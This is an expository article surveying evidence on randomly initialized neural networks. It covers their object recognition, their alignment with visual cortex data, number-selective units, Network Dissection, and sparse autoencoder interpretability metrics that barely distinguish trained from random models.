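Convolutional networks with random weights were useful for object recognition long before anyone found face-selective units in them. In 2009, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues measured how much a network gains from learning its filters in *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* With two layers of random filters and a trained classifier on top, their network recognized almost 63% of the images in Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object. Learning the filters raised accuracy to only a little over 65%. The random filters needed suitable rectifiers and pooling to perform this well.

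Untrained networks can also repair pictures. For *Deep Image Prior* (2018), Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky took a convolutional network that produces images, gave it random weights, and then adjusted the weights to make its output match a single damaged photograph. If x₀ is the photograph, z a fixed random input and f(z) the network's output, the procedure reduces:

‖f(z) − x₀‖²

Stopping training early gives a cleaner picture than the noisy image x₀, because the network reproduces smooth regions and repeated patterns sooner than it reproduces noise. The weights do change, but x₀ is the only photograph that influences them, so the bias towards photograph-like pictures must come from the assumptions about images built into convolution.

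These results make face-selective units less surprising, though neither requires any single unit to detect an object.

### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists use trained networks as models of the visual cortex, and they test untrained copies to find out how much of the networks' resemblance to the cortex comes from training. Many use representational similarity analysis (RSA). For every pair of images, they measure how much the network's responses to the two images differ, do the same for a brain area, and then correlate the two lists of differences. A high correlation means images with similar responses in one system tend to have similar responses in the other. Because RSA doesn't match units with neurons, a network could score well without any face-selective units.

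Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare networks with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area, in 15 adults who had viewed 92 images. A randomly initialized variant of AlexNet matched IT better than the standard trained AlexNet did, and the difference was significant in four of seven layers. Training the variant, with or without labels, made the match worse.

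The variant had a fixed edge filter at its input, which removed colour and increased local contrast, so part of its processing was hand-designed. Truzzi and Cusack doubt that the filter explains the result, because an edge detector alone had matched IT poorly in earlier work. In standard AlexNet, the architecture that Baek and colleagues used, training significantly improved the match in every layer except the first.

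Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine architectures against scans of 24 people viewing 62 images. They compared each trained network with a randomly initialized copy, both before and after reweighting the features within each layer to fit the brain data. They fitted and tested the weights on different people and images. The table shows the average share of the explainable variation in IT that the networks accounted for.

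| | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Features as they are | 12% | About 20% |
| Features reweighted to fit the brain | 21% | 48% |

Fitting random features to brain data raised the score about as much as training the network on over a million photographs. Training still more than doubled the score of the fitted networks. Even for the networks in the first row, Storrs and colleagues used brain data to decide how much weight to give each layer.

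Results from other visual areas also vary. *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition characterize the mouse visual system?* (Cadena, Sinz and colleagues, 2019) reports that networks with random weights predicted neural responses in mice as well as trained networks did. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) reports that random weights reduced a network's fit to responses to textures in V2, the second stage of the visual cortex.

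Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) make a stronger case for architecture in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. They built wide random networks that shrink the spatial grid through pooling while greatly increasing the number of channels. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of these networks with recordings from monkeys and humans, and the best convolutional ones came close to classic pretrained models. Similar expansion helped other architectures much less.

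This is good evidence that convolution and pooling produce features useful for predicting brain activity. But the researchers predicted that activity with a linear mapping, so brain data determined the weight of each random feature, much as labels did for the SVM that detected faces. More channels give the mapping more features to combine, and no single feature has to resemble a neuron.

Researchers can also use brain data to choose a network's architecture. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for convolutional architectures that match the brain. The resulting networks had random, untrained weights but matched the brain better than pretrained classifiers did. However, the search had selected their architectures for this match.

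### When brightness does as well as a network

An untrained network's apparent advantage over a trained one in matching the primary visual cortex (V1) depended on the analysis. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) compared trained and untrained versions of a small convolutional network with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 photographs. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the correlation with V1 was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the trained one. But a single brightness value for each photograph scored 0.054. The untrained network's lead also disappeared when the photographs were 32 pixels wide, like the training images.

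Leutenegger later analysed the same scans in 28 ways for *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026). The untrained network was clearly ahead in five analyses and the trained one in nine, with no clear difference in the other 14. In a second set of scans, from eight people, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network under that data set's standard normalization.

The lead depended on not subtracting the pattern of activity common to all images. Some voxels, the small blocks of tissue that fMRI measures, respond strongly to every image and others weakly, as do a network's units. If these general levels aren't subtracted, the RSA score depends mostly on how strongly each image activates the whole system, which in V1 tracks contrast. This overall strength dominated the untrained network's responses more than the trained network's.

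Leutenegger also predicted the V1 responses with ridge regression, a linear mapping that penalizes large weights. The trained network did better than untrained networks in both sets of scans, and in all eight people in the second set. But a model based only on local brightness and contrast did better than every network. A random network is therefore not always a sufficient control, and simple image measurements can be a stricter one. The analysis doesn't resolve the results for higher visual areas, because it did not include Truzzi and Cusack's variant or the wide networks of Kazemian and colleagues.

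Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Understanding CNNs as a Model of the Inferior Temporal Cortex*, argue that researchers need to know why a model resembles the brain as well as how closely. They examined the roles of perceptual and semantic features in the resemblance they found.

### Number-selective units

The KAIST group also reported units in untrained AlexNet that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots, in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021). A preliminary version, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), tested numbers from 1 to 30 with three sets of dot patterns. The group's explanation is that some units respond more as the number rises and others respond less, so a random combination of the two can peak at a number in between. The main challenge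 is that these units may respond to something other than number. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2020) points out that area and density usually vary with number. If every dot has the same size, more dots cover more area, and if the total area stays the same, each dot has to be smaller. Varied dot patterns reduce this problem, but Zhang and Wu's results suggest that tests with few images can miss such influences. Removing units provides stronger evidence. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) removed the units that preferred empty images from a network trained to recognize objects, and this specifically impaired the network's judgement of zero.

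### Concept detectors in Network Dissection

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network represent, use random weights to check their measures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did so in *Network Dissection*, which counts how many channels match concepts that people can name. They used pictures with labelled regions for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each channel, they marked the 0.5% of positions with the strongest responses across all the pictures, then compared the marked area with the area of each concept:

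IoU = area in both / area in at least one

A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union (IoU) of the area it marked and the concept's area exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because if the two areas are equally large, only about 8% of the marked area has to fall on the concept. Chance alone still wouldn't be enough to pass it. If a channel's strongest responses had nothing to do with the labels, it would mark about 0.5% of any concept's area, and its IoU could be no higher than about 0.005.

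Bau and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet with random weights than in networks trained to recognize objects or scenes. They applied the same rule to all of the networks, so its leniency can't explain the gap, which is good evidence that training produced most of the detectors. However, a channel that barely passes their rule would not count as a detector by the strict standard of Gale and colleagues.

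### Interpretable features in random language models

For language models, random weights sometimes score almost as well as trained ones. These models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the list x as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set:

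x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d are the same for every token, and most of the coefficients z, called latents, are zero. A latent that is active only in legal text, for example, looks like a feature for legal language.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. Another language model wrote an explanation of each latent from texts in which it was active. The explainer was then given texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the explanation. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

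In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In the smallest model, random weights scored lower than trained ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and others that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

Random transformers can score well because they preserve each token's identity. A token such as "court" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and an autoencoder can still identify the token after random layers transform that list. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random list each time a token occurred, the scores fell nearly to chance. A latent that responds to "court" is easy to explain, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything about courts. Random image filters likewise preserve differences already in the pictures.

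A different measure did separate the two kinds of network. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token i. With base-2 logarithms, a latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if their features became more abstract. In random models, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise in later layers.

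The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title identifies the scores as the problem, and Heap and colleagues do not deny that autoencoders can find learned features. They also discuss a study by Karvonen and others in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues attribute this contrast with their own result to differences between chess and language. Another possible reason is that a chess position depends on all the moves so far, so a latent that only recognizes the latest token can't represent it.

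### Randomizing the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the criticism by randomizing parts of the autoencoder while keeping the language model trained. In one version they fixed the autoencoder's directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the weights that determine when each latent is active. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The rest of the autoencoder learned as usual.

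| Measure | What it tests | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How much of the variation in the activity it reproduces | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | How well written explanations predict a latent's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | How well single latents match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | Whether changing latents makes precise changes in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

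Because the gaps are small, a high score on these measures is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the right directions. The language model may still have learned concepts, since its own weights were trained throughout, and even a random set of directions can pick up information learned in that training.

The version with a minimum cosine of 0.8 also leaves room for learning. In one of the models tested, each direction has 2,304 numbers, and two random directions of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, about 30 times the typical random value. This version lost only about 6% of the original's reconstruction score and matched its interpretability, but some of that success may come from learning, so the versions with completely fixed parts are a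 cleaner control.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, which let them check directly whether the autoencoders recovered the right features. This is rarely possible with a real language model. In the more realistic of two set-ups, where some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

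### Matching random and trained weights

A gap between trained and random networks is better evidence of learning if the networks are otherwise similar. Training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. Heap and colleagues therefore tested both Pythia's starting weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, the matched weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did, and the researchers suspect that weight size is the reason.

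Leutenegger's comparison of learning rules has a similar problem. Two of the rules started from weights about 2.4 times as large as the untrained network's, so differences between their scores and the untrained network's could come from the starting weights as well as from learning.

The overall size of the weights should matter less for face-selective units, but training also changes the mix of large and small weights and can shift the biases. Baek and colleagues could shuffle the weights of each trained network in the 2021 study, as they did with a trained network in 2019, and count its face-selective units again. This would show how much of the effect of training depends on how the weights are arranged.
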